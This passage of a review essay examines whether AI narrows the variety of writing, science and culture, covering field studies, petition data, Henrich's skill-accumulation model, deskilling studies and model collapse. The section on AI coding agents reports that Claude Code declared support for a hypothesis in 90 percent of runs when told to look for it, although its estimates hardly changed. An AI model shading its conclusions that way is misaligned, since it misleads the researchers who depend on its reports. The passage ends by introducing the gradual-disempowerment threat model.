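The choice of measure matters most for Shiiku and colleagues' result. They compared stories by the words they contained, giving more weight to words that were rare in the other stories. This method counts a paraphrase as new, and Li and colleagues found that the AI paraphrased more often than it made any other kind of change. By the same measure, people who kept writing about John's key would seem repetitive even if they invented a different ending each time. Embeddings reduce this problem but don't remove it, as the experiments with prompts for metaphors showed.

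None of these experiments varied the starting point alone. A direct test would give some groups a shared story to start from and let others start with their own, with and without AI in each case. It would need several groups of each kind to separate the effect of AI from chance, and readers to count the different plots.

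## Homogenization outside the laboratory

In an experiment, researchers decide who gets a chatbot and what they write with it, but elsewhere people decide for themselves, and many don't use AI at all. To find out whether writing and research are becoming more alike in practice, researchers have examined stories, news, scientific papers and petitions that people wrote for their own reasons. These texts rarely come with a comparison group, so a trend after 2022 may have causes other than AI.

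### Stories, local news and abstracts

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) reports three studies of seven collections, with more than 880,000 texts in total. Only one part of the work tracks writing over time. It covers 318,490 stories from a creative writing forum on Reddit, 379,583 articles from the American local news site Patch, and the abstracts of 80,238 papers on computational linguistics and computer vision. The data run from January 2018 to November 2024, or to November 2023 for Patch.

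The team scored each text on five measures of complexity, such as the ratio of distinct words to total words and the average distance between grammatically linked words. They then calculated the variance of the scores among texts from the same month. Low variance means the texts are about equally complex. They may still differ in every other way, since a ghost story and a love story can have the same score.

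To look for a break when ChatGPT came out, the team fitted this equation to the monthly figures:

variance = *a* + *b* × month + *c* × (1 after the launch, 0 before) + *d* × months since the launch

Here *b* is the trend before the launch, *c* is any sudden jump and *d* is the change in the trend.

| Texts | Trend before the launch | Jump at the launch | Trend after the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
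| Reddit stories | No clear trend | No clear jump | Falling |
| Patch articles | Slightly rising | Sharp fall | Falling, but the change is barely significant |
| Paper abstracts | Falling | No clear jump | Falling nearly three times as fast |

Variance fell in all three collections after the launch of ChatGPT, but ChatGPT explains some of the declines better than others. Slow adoption would produce a gradual decline like the one on Reddit. The sudden drop at Patch is harder to attribute to ChatGPT, because few reporters could have relied on it in its first weeks. A change in the site's editing could also have caused the drop.

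Sourati and colleagues also tested whether the share of AI-written texts in earlier months helped predict the variance in later ones. It did for abstracts and Reddit, but not for Patch. The Reddit result is fragile because the test looked back over 20 months of both AI use and variance, which is a lot to estimate from 83 months of data, only 24 of them after the launch.

Average complexity rose over the same period. Part of the narrowing may therefore come from the plainest writers catching up with the rest.

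### Undetected AI, new authors and new topics

The team estimated AI use with Binoculars, a program that flags text that is unusually predictable to a language model. In benchmark tests, it catches more than 95 percent of AI-written texts and wrongly flags fewer than 1 percent of human ones. But if 2 percent of texts came from AI and the program worked at exactly those rates, about a third of flagged texts would be human. Its accuracy is unknown on texts that people and models wrote together, which may be the most common kind. For example, it may classify a text as human even if a chatbot polished every second sentence.

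The people posting may also have changed. A forum could lose its most eccentric writers, or gain people who would never have posted a story without a chatbot's help. Either could reduce the variance even if nobody's style changed. Following the same people from before 2022 would remove this problem, but the Reddit and Patch figures come from whoever was writing each month.

Many researchers in computational linguistics also turned to language models after 2022, and papers on the same subject tend to share vocabulary. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found that the range of topics in computer science has been narrowing almost linearly as the field concentrates on deep learning and generative AI. These changes in topic could explain some of the fall in variance among the abstracts, especially the part that began before ChatGPT.

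### What happens when a model rewrites old texts

The widely reported fall of 21 to 50 percent comes from a separate test, in which Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. Because the authors, topics and dates stayed the same, only the models could have caused the change.

The main results cover 12 combinations of instruction, model and collection, using two instructions, one to rephrase the text and one to improve its grammar. Variance fell significantly in ten combinations, including one where the fall was closer to 18 percent than 21. It also fell in an eleventh, but that could have been due to chance. In the twelfth, where Llama 3 corrected the grammar of abstracts, variance rose by 23 percent.

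These figures apply when every text goes through the same model. In real life only some do, and the effect on the whole collection can then be much smaller or even point the other way. If a share *s* of the texts goes through a model, then

total variance = (1 − *s*) × variance of untouched texts + *s* × variance of rewritten texts + *s*(1 − *s*) × *D*²

where *D* is the gap between the average scores of the two kinds of text. Set the variance of untouched texts at 1 and suppose the model cuts it to 0.75. If half of the writers use the model and *D* is 0, the total falls to 0.875. If rewriting also raises the average score by 0.8, the total is 1.035, slightly higher than before anyone used AI. Once everybody uses the model, it drops to 0.75. A community could therefore seem to be growing more varied while it is halfway to uniformity.

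The rewritten texts stayed close in meaning to the originals, as measured with an embedding model and judged by four of the researchers, who checked 20 pairs. Abdulhai and colleagues found larger changes of meaning in student essays, so the size of the change probably depends on the text and on how researchers measure meaning.

### Clues about the writer

Readers and researchers can guess something about people from how they write. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to do this with speeches in the US Congress, student essays, reactions to news stories and Facebook posts, then tested them on versions rewritten by a model. Accuracy fell by 5 to 9 points on a 100-point scale. It fell from 66 to 59 for political party, where random guessing would score 49, and from 35 to 26 for age group, where random guessing would score 24.

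When the classifiers made errors on rewritten texts, they tended to judge the writers to be older, male, Democratic and less empathetic. However, the team had trained the classifiers only on original texts, so others trained on rewritten texts might find clues that these missed.

The final study avoids this problem by checking known links between words and traits directly. In the original speeches, women used more words for negative emotions than men did, by a quarter of a standard deviation. After rewriting, the gap was less than a tenth of a standard deviation and no longer significant. The link between valuing purity and using religious words remained intact. But some of the links that the paper counts as lost hardly changed. The correlation between extraversion and pronouns, for example, fell from 0.064 to 0.055, which was enough to make it no longer statistically significant.

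### The same kinds of words in 34 languages

All of these texts are in English. For *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Tom Juzek had GPT-4.1-mini read the first half of up to 100,000 news sentences in each language and write the second half. Juzek then compared its endings with the real ones to list the words that the model overuses. The lists were similar across languages. Verbs meaning "emphasize" or "highlight" ranked high in 24 of the languages, and nouns such as "importance" in 20.

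Juzek then tracked how often each language's top 20 words appeared in news from 2020–2021 to 2023–2024. The words became more common in 26 of the 34 languages. Across all 34, their frequency rose by an average of 15.1 percent, while words that the model uses about as often as people do became 4.5 percent rarer. The rise was 89 percent in Romanian, 71 percent in German and 25 percent in English. In Persian, Japanese and Korean, the words became 22 to 33 percent rarer.

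The overused words did better than the comparison words in 28 languages. That would happen by chance about once in 10,000 tries if each language were an independent coin toss, but languages aren't independent, because much of the world's press covers the same events, and the earlier period fell in the pandemic. The set of news sites also changed from year to year, and the data don't record which sentence came from which site.

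The spread of a word does not prove homogenization either. If the share of articles containing "emphasize" rises from 1 percent to 1.15 percent, two random articles become slightly more likely to differ in whether they contain it. Juzek does not claim that languages are already converging, and cites a study of English-language news that found more chatbot vocabulary but no clear homogenization.

### A petition site adds a writing tool

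The best evidence of cause and effect outside the laboratory comes from Change.org, a site where people write petitions and collect signatures. In 2023 it added a tool that turns a short description of a cause into a full petition. The United States, Britain and Canada got full access on 2 October, and Australia got it eleven weeks later. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, used the delay to estimate the tool's effect:

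effect = change in the three countries with the tool − change in Australia

Anything that affected all four countries equally, such as the spread of ChatGPT, cancels out. The method assumes that petitions in the four countries would have followed the same trends without the tool, as they had before it arrived.

The average similarity between two petitions from the same week and country rose by 0.056, or 23 percent. The median petition grew by 54 words, from 110, and its language became about a grade and a half harder to read. In titles, verbs like "implement" and "establish" became more common relative to "stop" and "let". The vocabulary within each petition became more varied even as the petitions grew more alike.

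Corpus and colleagues measured the effect of access to the tool, so they did not need to know who used it. They estimate that the tool wrote more than half of the petitions in the countries that had it. If it wrote exactly half, both petitions were AI-written in only a quarter of pairs. If similarity rose only in those pairs, it must have risen there by about 0.22, nearly doubling the earlier average of 0.24.

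New authors don't explain the change, because the number of people writing petitions stayed about the same and the results held for those who wrote petitions both before and after the tool arrived.

Raters thought the petitions from the period when the tool was available were better written and more persuasive, but these petitions did no better with the public. The share that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points (confidence interval −6.4 to +1.3), and the share with at least ten signatures did not rise. The paper suggests that AI may make texts less individual and so less compelling. Another possibility is that a petition's success depends mainly on its cause and on who its author knows.

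The team preregistered most of its analysis but added the part on similarity later. One model with one hidden prompt wrote all the drafts, so people who choose among several chatbots and write their own prompts may end up with more varied texts. The embeddings also don't show whether people began to ask for the same things or asked for different things in the same phrases.

### Similar style, different ideas

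Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* They had GPT-5-mini rewrite 1,375 student essays on car-free cities or the American electoral college, and had GPT-5 score features of the results. The variance in how the essays held together fell by 70 to 78 percent, but the essays differed more in the range of perspectives they covered. When the instructions asked for stronger arguments and for counterarguments, the depth of argument also varied more.

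No students were writing live in this simulation, and one OpenAI model graded another's work. Greater variance in the perspectives score also doesn't mean that the students held more varied opinions.

The study of topics in science found a similar difference between form and content. Papers in the health and life sciences seemed to converge sharply after 2022, but much of the convergence disappeared when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases, because the papers had come to share a format more than a subject. Topic diversity in physics and mathematics stayed flat.

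### AI and the range of science

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. *Nature* published the study in 2026. A language model identified 310,957 of the papers, or 0.75 percent, as using AI. Most of that AI was older machine learning, such as programs that classify images, and results for the chatbot era are preliminary.

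Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Early-career scientists who used AI became research project leaders 1.4 years sooner than those who didn't. The advantage in papers and citations remained among scientists with similar early careers, but ambition could still explain part of it, since ambitious people may adopt new tools sooner.

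To measure the range of topics, the team drew batches of papers and calculated the "diameter" of each batch's embeddings. Batches of AI papers were 4.63 percent narrower than batches of other papers, and the difference appeared in more than 70 percent of about 200 subfields. The likely reason is that AI needs plenty of data, so scientists who use it work on topics where data is abundant. Papers that built on AI work also engaged with one another 22 percent less.

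The 4.63 percent figure is a difference in topic range between papers that use AI and papers that don't. The paper describes it as a shrinking of the topics studied across science, and others repeat this, including *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026). But while more than 99 percent of papers don't use AI, the narrower range of those that do can't narrow science as a whole unless AI draws people away from topics that nobody else then takes up.

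Other work also finds a difference between the groups. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) reports that in most fields, the five most common topics make up a larger share of AI papers than of other papers, by 20 percentage points. Evidence on change over time is more mixed. *AI是否正让文化和认知走向同质化* (刘, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes a study of more than 400,000 papers in which both content and style grew more alike after ChatGPT's release. The flat lines for physics and mathematics suggest that this didn't happen in every field.

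More capable AI might reverse this narrowing. *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes economic models by Joshua Gans in which moderately capable AI makes familiar areas easier to work in, so scientists stay there, while very capable AI makes it worthwhile to explore less familiar areas. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) similarly treats the narrowing as evidence about current tools, and suggests that better ones could deliberately vary their assumptions and methods.

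### Do AI agents analyse data in the same way?

If scientists hand their analysis to a few AI agents, their methods could converge even when their topics don't. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) tested this by having two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, analyze whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Seventy-three human teams had already answered this question independently from the same data. Each agent did the whole analysis 20 times, with no memory of earlier runs.

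| | Statistical models per team or run | Models showing no clear effect |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of the human teams | 16 | 59% |
| Codex | 18 | 61% |
| Claude Code | 53 | 77% |

The agents' estimates were mostly close to the human ones. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the agents' methods were at least as varied as the humans', which is evidence against the simplest version of the worry about convergence.

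However, an agent that tries many methods in every run can still repeat itself from one run to the next, and there are some signs of this. All 40 of the agents' plans were large enough to cover the main outcomes with two measures of immigration, compared with 40 percent of the human plans. Codex used ordinary linear regression in 95 percent of its runs. When the agents combined several survey questions into one scale, both agents departed from human practice in the same direction, perhaps because they chose more uniform sets of questions. The runs also all addressed a single, well-known research question, and the agents could search the web.

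Interpretation was easier to influence than method. When instructed to look for results that supported the hypothesis, Claude Code declared support in 90 percent of its runs, up from 10 percent, although its estimates hardly changed. If many researchers hoping for the same result used such an agent, their conclusions could converge even if their methods did not.

### The case for resilience

According to 刘's summary of a *Nature* feature of 1 September 2026, Alberto Acerbi, who studied how language models retell stories, points out that globalization reduced some large-scale kinds of diversity, such as the number of languages, while new small cultures kept appearing. The article adds that people want to be distinctive, and that many now avoid words and sentence patterns that sound like AI.

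*A Theory of Information, Variation* (2025) proposes another source of resilience, which is that people can combine knowledge from separate fields more easily when AI puts it into one standard form. The argument is theoretical, and the proposed benefit depends on people engaging actively with the technology. Jansson sees an opposing force, because models trained on today's norms may reproduce them around the world and pass them on to later models through new training text.

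Acerbi's observation is evidence against the idea that contact between cultures must end in uniformity. It doesn't show that diversity holds steady, which also depends on what kinds of cultures appear and how long they last. A new music scene, for example, is a poor replacement for a language. To see the effect of lifespan, suppose 100 small cultures, such as music scenes or online communities with their own slang, appear each year and last ten years on average. There will be about 1,000 at any time. If AI halves their lifespan, because outsiders' chatbots pick up and spread their slang sooner, the number will settle at about 500, even with 100 new ones a year.

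The wish to be distinctive has limits too, since people can avoid only the signs of AI that they recognize, as with "delve".

Testing resilience would require tracking many communities, starting before 2022, and recording when each one appears, how far its language and ideas differ from those of others, and when it dissolves or blends in. Researchers would need to sort the ideas by hand, at least in a sample, to avoid mistaking similar wording for similar ideas. They would also need logs of AI use from volunteers who keep writing throughout, and staggered introductions of AI like the one at Change.org, but lasting years instead of eleven weeks. If culture is resilient, communities with early access to AI should keep producing new variants and stay distinct for as long as those without it. Otherwise, the differences between communities should shrink first where AI arrived first, even if each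 community becomes more varied internally.

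## Whether culture keeps accumulating when people rely on AI

The foragers of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps. They used seven tools, four of them made only for this purpose, and knew how to straighten four kinds of wood. Hardly anyone could work all this out alone. Researchers use the term *cumulative culture* for skills and knowledge that build up over generations beyond what one person could invent.

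A culture's skills grow when someone does a thing unusually well and others copy it. If AI narrows the range of what people produce, as it does in many writing experiments, unusually good work may become rarer. But AI also helps people do competent work sooner. Whether skills keep growing depends on which effect is larger. An anthropologist's model, built to explain the loss of tools, offers a way to compare the two.

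### How skill grows when most copies are worse

Most learners end up less skilled than the person they learn from, so copying should slowly wear a skill down. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, worked out when the skill improves instead. In his model, each of *N* learners copies the most skilled person in the population. A typical learner falls short of that person's skill by α, the learning error, which is larger for skills that are harder to learn. Learners' results also vary, with spread β, because people make different mistakes and try different things. A few learners end up better than the person they copied, and the next generation copies the best of them.

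Henrich assumed that the results follow a *Gumbel distribution*, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of very good results. Its average lies 0.577β above its peak, and the best of *N* results lies, on average, β(0.577 + ln *N*) above the peak. If the present generation's skills peak at *m*, then

- the average skill now is *m* + 0.577β
- the best person's skill is *m* + β(0.577 + ln *N*)
- the average skill of those who copy the best person is *m* + β(0.577 + ln *N*) − α + 0.577β.

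Subtracting the present average from the learners' average gives

change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

Henrich derived this from the Price equation. Selection contributes β ln *N*, because everyone copies the best person instead of an average one. Transformation contributes −α + 0.577β, because most copies are worse than the original.

The skill improves only if *N* is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). When α is 5 and β is 1, 84 learners are enough. A harder skill, with α at 8 and β still 1, needs about 1,670. If a population shrank from 4,000 learners to 1,000, it would keep improving the easier skill but gradually lose the harder one.

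Henrich thought Tasmanians lost their most difficult skills because isolation left too few learners to sustain them. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had hundreds more. Bone tools had disappeared from the Tasmanian archaeological record about 3,500 years ago, although stone tools had improved slightly.

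### Adding AI to the model

*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) extends Henrich's model to people who learn with AI. In *complement* use, people ask the AI for suggestions and guidance but produce most of the work themselves. In *substitute* use, they give the AI a little input and let it produce most of the work. The researchers assume that complement and substitute use reduce both learning error and the variation in people's results, and that substitute use reduces them more.

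In the main comparison, complement use cuts α by 20 percent and β by 5 percent, and substitute use cuts both by half. The table applies these cuts to a skill with α = 5 and β = 1, in a population of 1,000 learners who all use AI in the same way.

| | α | β | Average learner, compared with the person copied | Change in average skill per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 1 | −4.42 | +2.48 |
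| Complement use | 4 | 0.95 | −3.45 | +3.11 |
| Substitute use | 2.5 | 0.5 | −2.21 | +1.24 |

An individual learner gets the best expected result from substitute use, falling only 2.21 short of the person she copies. But the population advances only as far as its best learner does. The last column also gives the amount by which the best of the 1,000 learners is expected to surpass the person they all copied, and this amount is smallest under substitute use.

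In this model, AI slows accumulation only if the percentage cut in β, divided by the percentage cut in α, is greater than α / (β(0.577 + ln *N*)), which here is 0.67. The ratio is 1 for substitute use, which therefore slows accumulation, and 0.25 for complement use, which does not. In a group of 20 learners, the skill would decline by 1.43 per generation without AI, and substitute use would halve that loss. Reducing variation matters less in a small group because few learners are likely to surpass their teacher even without AI.

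Zhong and colleagues also ran simulations, 100 for each condition, in which a tenth of the population started out using AI and others could adopt it. The population with substitute users had the higher median skill at first, but the one with complement users overtook it after 18 generations. A generation here is one round of learning, which could be a year's intake of students or a single season. The 18 depends on the chosen values of α and β, so it isn't a forecast.

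### Why substitute use spreads anyway

In these simulations, people also copy each other's habits of using AI. Each person meets someone at random and is more likely to adopt their habit if the other person is more skilled. If the other person's skill is higher by just 0.1, the chance of adopting the habit is 73 percent.

When all three habits exist in one population, everyone learns from the same top performer, so substitute users do best on average and their habit takes over. Other people are more likely to produce an exceptional result, but substitute users can then copy it like everyone else, so they benefit from variation they do little to produce. Doshi and Hauser described a similar dilemma among story writers.

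Zhong and colleagues tested whether *group selection*, the spread of habits that help one group do better than others, could keep substitute use from taking over. They divided 1,000 people into three groups. One started without AI, one with a few complement users and one with a few substitute users. In one run, people had 85 percent of their encounters within their own group. Substitute use spread so slowly between groups that the complement users' group pulled ahead before substitute use reached it. Complement use then spread to the other groups. Without group boundaries, substitute use took over.

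The paper's stated settings for this run give both kinds of use the same 20 percent cut in learning error, although the paper assumes that substitute use cuts it more. With those settings, substitute users would have no advantage for group selection to overcome. In a broader set of runs, which does give them an advantage, complement use prevailed only when the within-group share was above about 0.9.

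Even in the broader set, complement use cuts β by 50 percent, as much as *substitute* use did in the main comparison. The result is therefore better support for the general claim that a habit that preserves more variation can win if groups are separate enough than for any particular way of using AI.

Few real groups are that closed. A company or school with its own rules on AI may come close during working hours, but its members also pick up habits from friends and strangers online. Boundaries also limit useful contact between groups. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* models populations that develop separately and then meet, and finds that they can combine their inventions into new ones. In Zhong and colleagues' grouped simulations, habits of using AI spread between groups but skills do not, so this benefit is left out.

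The researchers recommend keeping organizations distinct, building several specialized AI models instead of one general model, and training them on more varied data. The last two would matter even if group selection failed, because groups that share one AI model can become alike despite being separate.

### How far to trust Henrich's model

*Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* discusses Bentley and O'Brien's criticism that Henrich's result may depend on two strong assumptions. One concerns the shape of the distribution, and the other is that learners copy extremely skilled people rather than copying at random or following social cues.

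The conclusion about AI depends heavily on the shape of the distribution. If learners' results follow a bell curve with the same average and standard deviation as before, the best of 1,000 is 3.24 standard deviations above the average, compared with 5.39 for the Gumbel distribution. The change per generation becomes −0.27 without AI, +0.50 with complement use and −0.13 with substitute use. Complement use is still the best for the population, but substitute use is now slightly better than no AI. Substitute use therefore holds a culture back only if exceptional successes are fairly common, as they may be in inventing but probably aren't in spelling.

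The assumption about whom people copy matters just as much. If each learner can compare only ten people, then ten replaces *N* in the formula, and average skill falls by about 2.1 in the next generation even without AI. AI could help by finding better examples. People who use AI as a substitute would get back to +2.48 if they learned from the best of 12,000 people instead of 1,000. Zhong and colleagues accept that AI may widen the search but doubt that this would change the ranking of the two kinds of use, since both would benefit.

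Evidence on population size is mixed:

- Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, compared 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger ones had more tools and more complex ones.
- *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports an experiment in which people made paper planes. The planes flew further over the generations when each person could learn from one predecessor, but not when they could learn from two or four, perhaps because people could not keep so many designs in mind. The paper also cites a review that disputes the Tasmanian decline, since Tasmanians went on making clothes, canoes and stone tools.
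- Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, showed that population size matters much less in such models under a different definition of complexity.

None of this work tests what happens when the spread of results shrinks, though the spread is the part of the formula that matters most for AI. An experiment could test this by having chains of people improve a design with and without AI, and recording the best and average results in each generation.

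AI might also shorten the generations, a possibility that Zhong and colleagues mention but did not model. Two rounds of substitute use add as much skill as one round without AI, so substitute use would have to double the pace of learning to match learning without AI, and make it 2.5 times as fast to match complement use. Faster learning seems plausible in mathematics, where people simplified an AI-discovered algorithm within weeks, and less plausible for skills that take years of physical practice.

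The model is also limited because it assumes that every improvement starts with a person. Machines now make discoveries too, and when people can learn from those discoveries, as Go players did, their skill can rise even if their results vary less.

### Does AI reduce learning error?

Henrich's formula is about skill, which the next generation learns from people. The assumption that AI reduces learning error is plausible if α instead measures the quality of the finished work, but someone can hand in excellent work and have learned little from doing it. To find out how much people have learned, researchers have to test them again without the AI.

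Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers to complete two tasks using a software library they had never used. A random half had access to an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average, out of 27, and had not finished the tasks significantly faster.

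Scores varied greatly with how people used the assistant. Four people who had it write the code averaged 39 percent on the quiz, and four who kept asking it to find and fix their errors averaged 24 percent. Seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65 percent. Two small groups that asked for both code and explanations did at least as well. This looks like the distinction between using AI as a substitute and using it as a complement, but people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may already have been better learners.

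In the second experiment of *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), people worked through fraction problems with or without a chatbot, then tried three more without it. Among the 585 people analysed, those who had used the chatbot solved 71 percent of the final problems, compared with 77 percent for the others. The gap was 17 points in the first experiment, but the way the researchers excluded weak participants may have inflated it. People who said they had mainly asked the chatbot for answers solved 65 percent, and those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent. The groups had similar scores on a test beforehand, which makes prior ability a less likely explanation.

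Unaided scores also varied slightly more among people who had used the chatbot, with a standard deviation of 0.36 compared with 0.32, which seems to contradict the assumption that AI narrows the spread of skill. The extra variation probably came from people who did badly, since nobody can score above three out of three. Accumulation depends on the very best results, which a short test of fractions can't measure.

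Both trials lasted about an hour or less and tested people immediately afterward, so they show that AI can interfere with learning in one session but not how skilled its users become over years. The effect on accumulation could still be large. If using AI as a substitute halves the spread of people's own skills but leaves their learning error at 5, average skill falls by 1.26 per generation instead of rising by 1.24.

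### Do experts lose skills they already have?

The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes novices who never acquire a skill from experts who lose one through lack of practice. The best-known evidence of experts losing a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor checks the bowel for *adenomas*, growths that can become cancerous. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. After the centres introduced AI, the doctors used it on some days and not on others. In examinations without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before the introduction and in 22.4 percent in the three months after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval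 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed capacity for other patients, and the number of examinations in the study nearly doubled. The centres with the highest detection rates beforehand also had the largest falls, which can happen by chance after an unusually good period. Even when doctors had AI switched on in the second period, they found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, fewer than they had found without AI in the first. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, although a general loss of attention among doctors could produce the same pattern.

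Later evidence points the other way. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. (Polyps are growths that include adenomas.)

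| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in either group after AI was introduced. The less experienced doctors did not lose skill, but they did not clearly gain any either. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate but includes one of about 5 points. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a study of 4,712 patients at a single centre, also found that detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced.

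The case that AI erodes experts' skills is therefore weak so far, at least in colonoscopy. The case that it can keep beginners from learning is stronger, and beginners matter more for accumulation because every expert starts as a beginner. But the comparison is not quite fair, because the colonoscopy system points at a spot and leaves the doctor to examine it, while a chatbot can do the whole task. An expert who handed over all the work might lose more skill than these doctors did.

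### Rogers' paradox

Copying can also fail to help a population even when nobody loses skills. For example, people in a village might need to know which well is safe, and the answer might change from time to time. Testing the wells takes effort and sometimes gives the wrong answer. Copying a neighbour takes no effort, but the neighbour's answer may be out of date.

While copiers are rare, most of their neighbours have tested the wells themselves, so copiers do better than testers and copying spreads. As it spreads, fewer people test, and more of the copied answers are out of date. This continues until copiers do no better than testers. The testers' results never depended on anyone else, so the village ends up no better off than when everybody tested. The anthropologist Alan Rogers discovered this in 1988. It became known as *Rogers' paradox* because it seems to conflict with the fact that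 culture has plainly helped humans a great deal.

*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) added an AI system to simulations of this kind, with 1,000 people and a world that changed once every 100 rounds on average. People who learned for themselves incurred a small penalty and succeeded about 63 percent of the time. The AI learned from everyone at once, so its answers were as accurate as the population's average, and people could consult it without penalty. In the long run, the population did exactly as well as it would have without any copying or AI. This remained true when the AI was given a lower penalty or higher reliability relative to human neighbours.

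Removing access to the AI whenever people could expect to do better alone didn't help the population either, although it greatly reduced reliance on it. The population did benefit from *critical social learning*, in which people take the AI's answer, check whether it works, and learn for themselves if it doesn't. If the AI is right 60 percent of the time and a person's own attempt succeeds 63 percent of the time, the chance of getting the right answer is 1 − 0.4 × 0.37, or about 85 percent.

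This remedy works only if people can recognize a wrong answer. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the AI users fell furthest behind the other participants on questions about finding errors in code. That comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that relying on AI may weaken the ability to spot errors, which critical learners need.

Collins and colleagues also simulated a loss of skill. Each time people learned from the AI, their chance of success when learning alone fell by a tenth, so after ten uses it was about 35 percent of its original value. Critical learners who could consult only the AI then did worse than critical learners without this loss. If they could also learn from other people, at a higher cost, they gradually returned to human teachers and the population recovered. The colonoscopy studies give no reason to expect so steep a loss, but the simulation shows the importance of keeping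 human teachers available.

In another version, the AI could investigate the world for itself, as systems that search for proofs now do. The population benefited substantially if the AI's own learning used few resources and usually succeeded. If it often failed, the population did worse than before, unless people checked its answers.

Rogers' model explains little about accumulation because a behaviour in it is either right or wrong, and nobody can improve on the right one. The model applies best to knowledge that goes out of date, such as which medicines still work against an infection, and less well to mathematics, where a theorem stays true after people stop checking it.

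### When models learn from models

AI systems face a version of the same problem, because language models learn partly from text written by earlier models. In 2023, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described how a model trained largely on machine-made data can get worse, a process called *model collapse*. Zhong and colleagues explain that such data simplify the original data, and each new model then learns the simplified version.

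Repeated sampling from a bell curve shows how this happens. Suppose we draw 100 numbers from a bell curve, calculate their mean and variance, and discard the numbers. We then draw 100 new numbers from a bell curve with that mean and variance, and repeat. The variance of 100 numbers around their own mean is on average 1 percent smaller than that of the curve they came from, so after 100 rounds an average of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, of the original variance is left.

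The average understates the usual loss because a few runs, by chance, retain much more variance than the rest. The median run retains only about 13 percent of the original variance. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when calculating the variance corrects the average, but the median run still retains only about 36 percent.

This is drift, with a computer program in place of people who copy one another, and rare variants are again the likeliest to disappear.

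The standard reply is that developers can keep the original data. Suppose they add each round's 100 new numbers to the existing data and fit the next curve to all of it. Each new batch then changes the result less than the one before. The average variance never falls below about 98 percent of the original, however many rounds there are, even though almost all the data is eventually machine-made.

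This is a good answer to the claim that collapse is inevitable, but it assumes that developers keep the old data and don't filter out the unusual parts. The old data also preserves only the variation that existed when it was collected. A model still needs new human writing to learn about later slang, techniques and ideas, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that such writing is getting harder to identify.

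### Knowledge that people stop looking for

Andrew Peterson uses the term *knowledge collapse* for a process in which people come to rely on AI because it is cheap, and the AI gives them mostly common, central knowledge. Rarer ideas may still exist in archives, but fewer people learn them or build on them.

Even a single step can have a large effect. Suppose opinions on how to treat an illness follow a bell curve, and a chatbot reports only those within one standard deviation of the average. It covers about 68 percent of the opinions, but the opinions its users see have only 29 percent of the original variance. In the earlier bell-curve example, model collapse took dozens of rounds to remove that much variance, while here it is lost in one step even though the training data are intact.

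People, unlike AI models, can choose what to learn from. If rare knowledge is valuable enough, somebody has a reason to find it, and a chatbot can make the search easier for a user who asks for unusual sources. But people have to suspect that there is something to find. The person who searches also does all the work, while everyone who later copies the result benefits, so too few people may search even when everyone would gain if more did. Universities, libraries and research funders already pay some people to study subjects that few others do, and that work becomes more valuable if everybody else starts from the same summary.

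## Whether culture would still serve human interests

A culture can keep gaining skills and still serve its members badly. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen as AI replaces human work and thought in the economy, government and culture. They use *gradual disempowerment* to mean people losing influence over these systems bit by bit, without any AI suddenly seizing power.

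Jan Kulveit develops the part about culture in an essay, *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*. The argument has four steps:

1. Every custom, story and belief has so far needed human minds to carry it.
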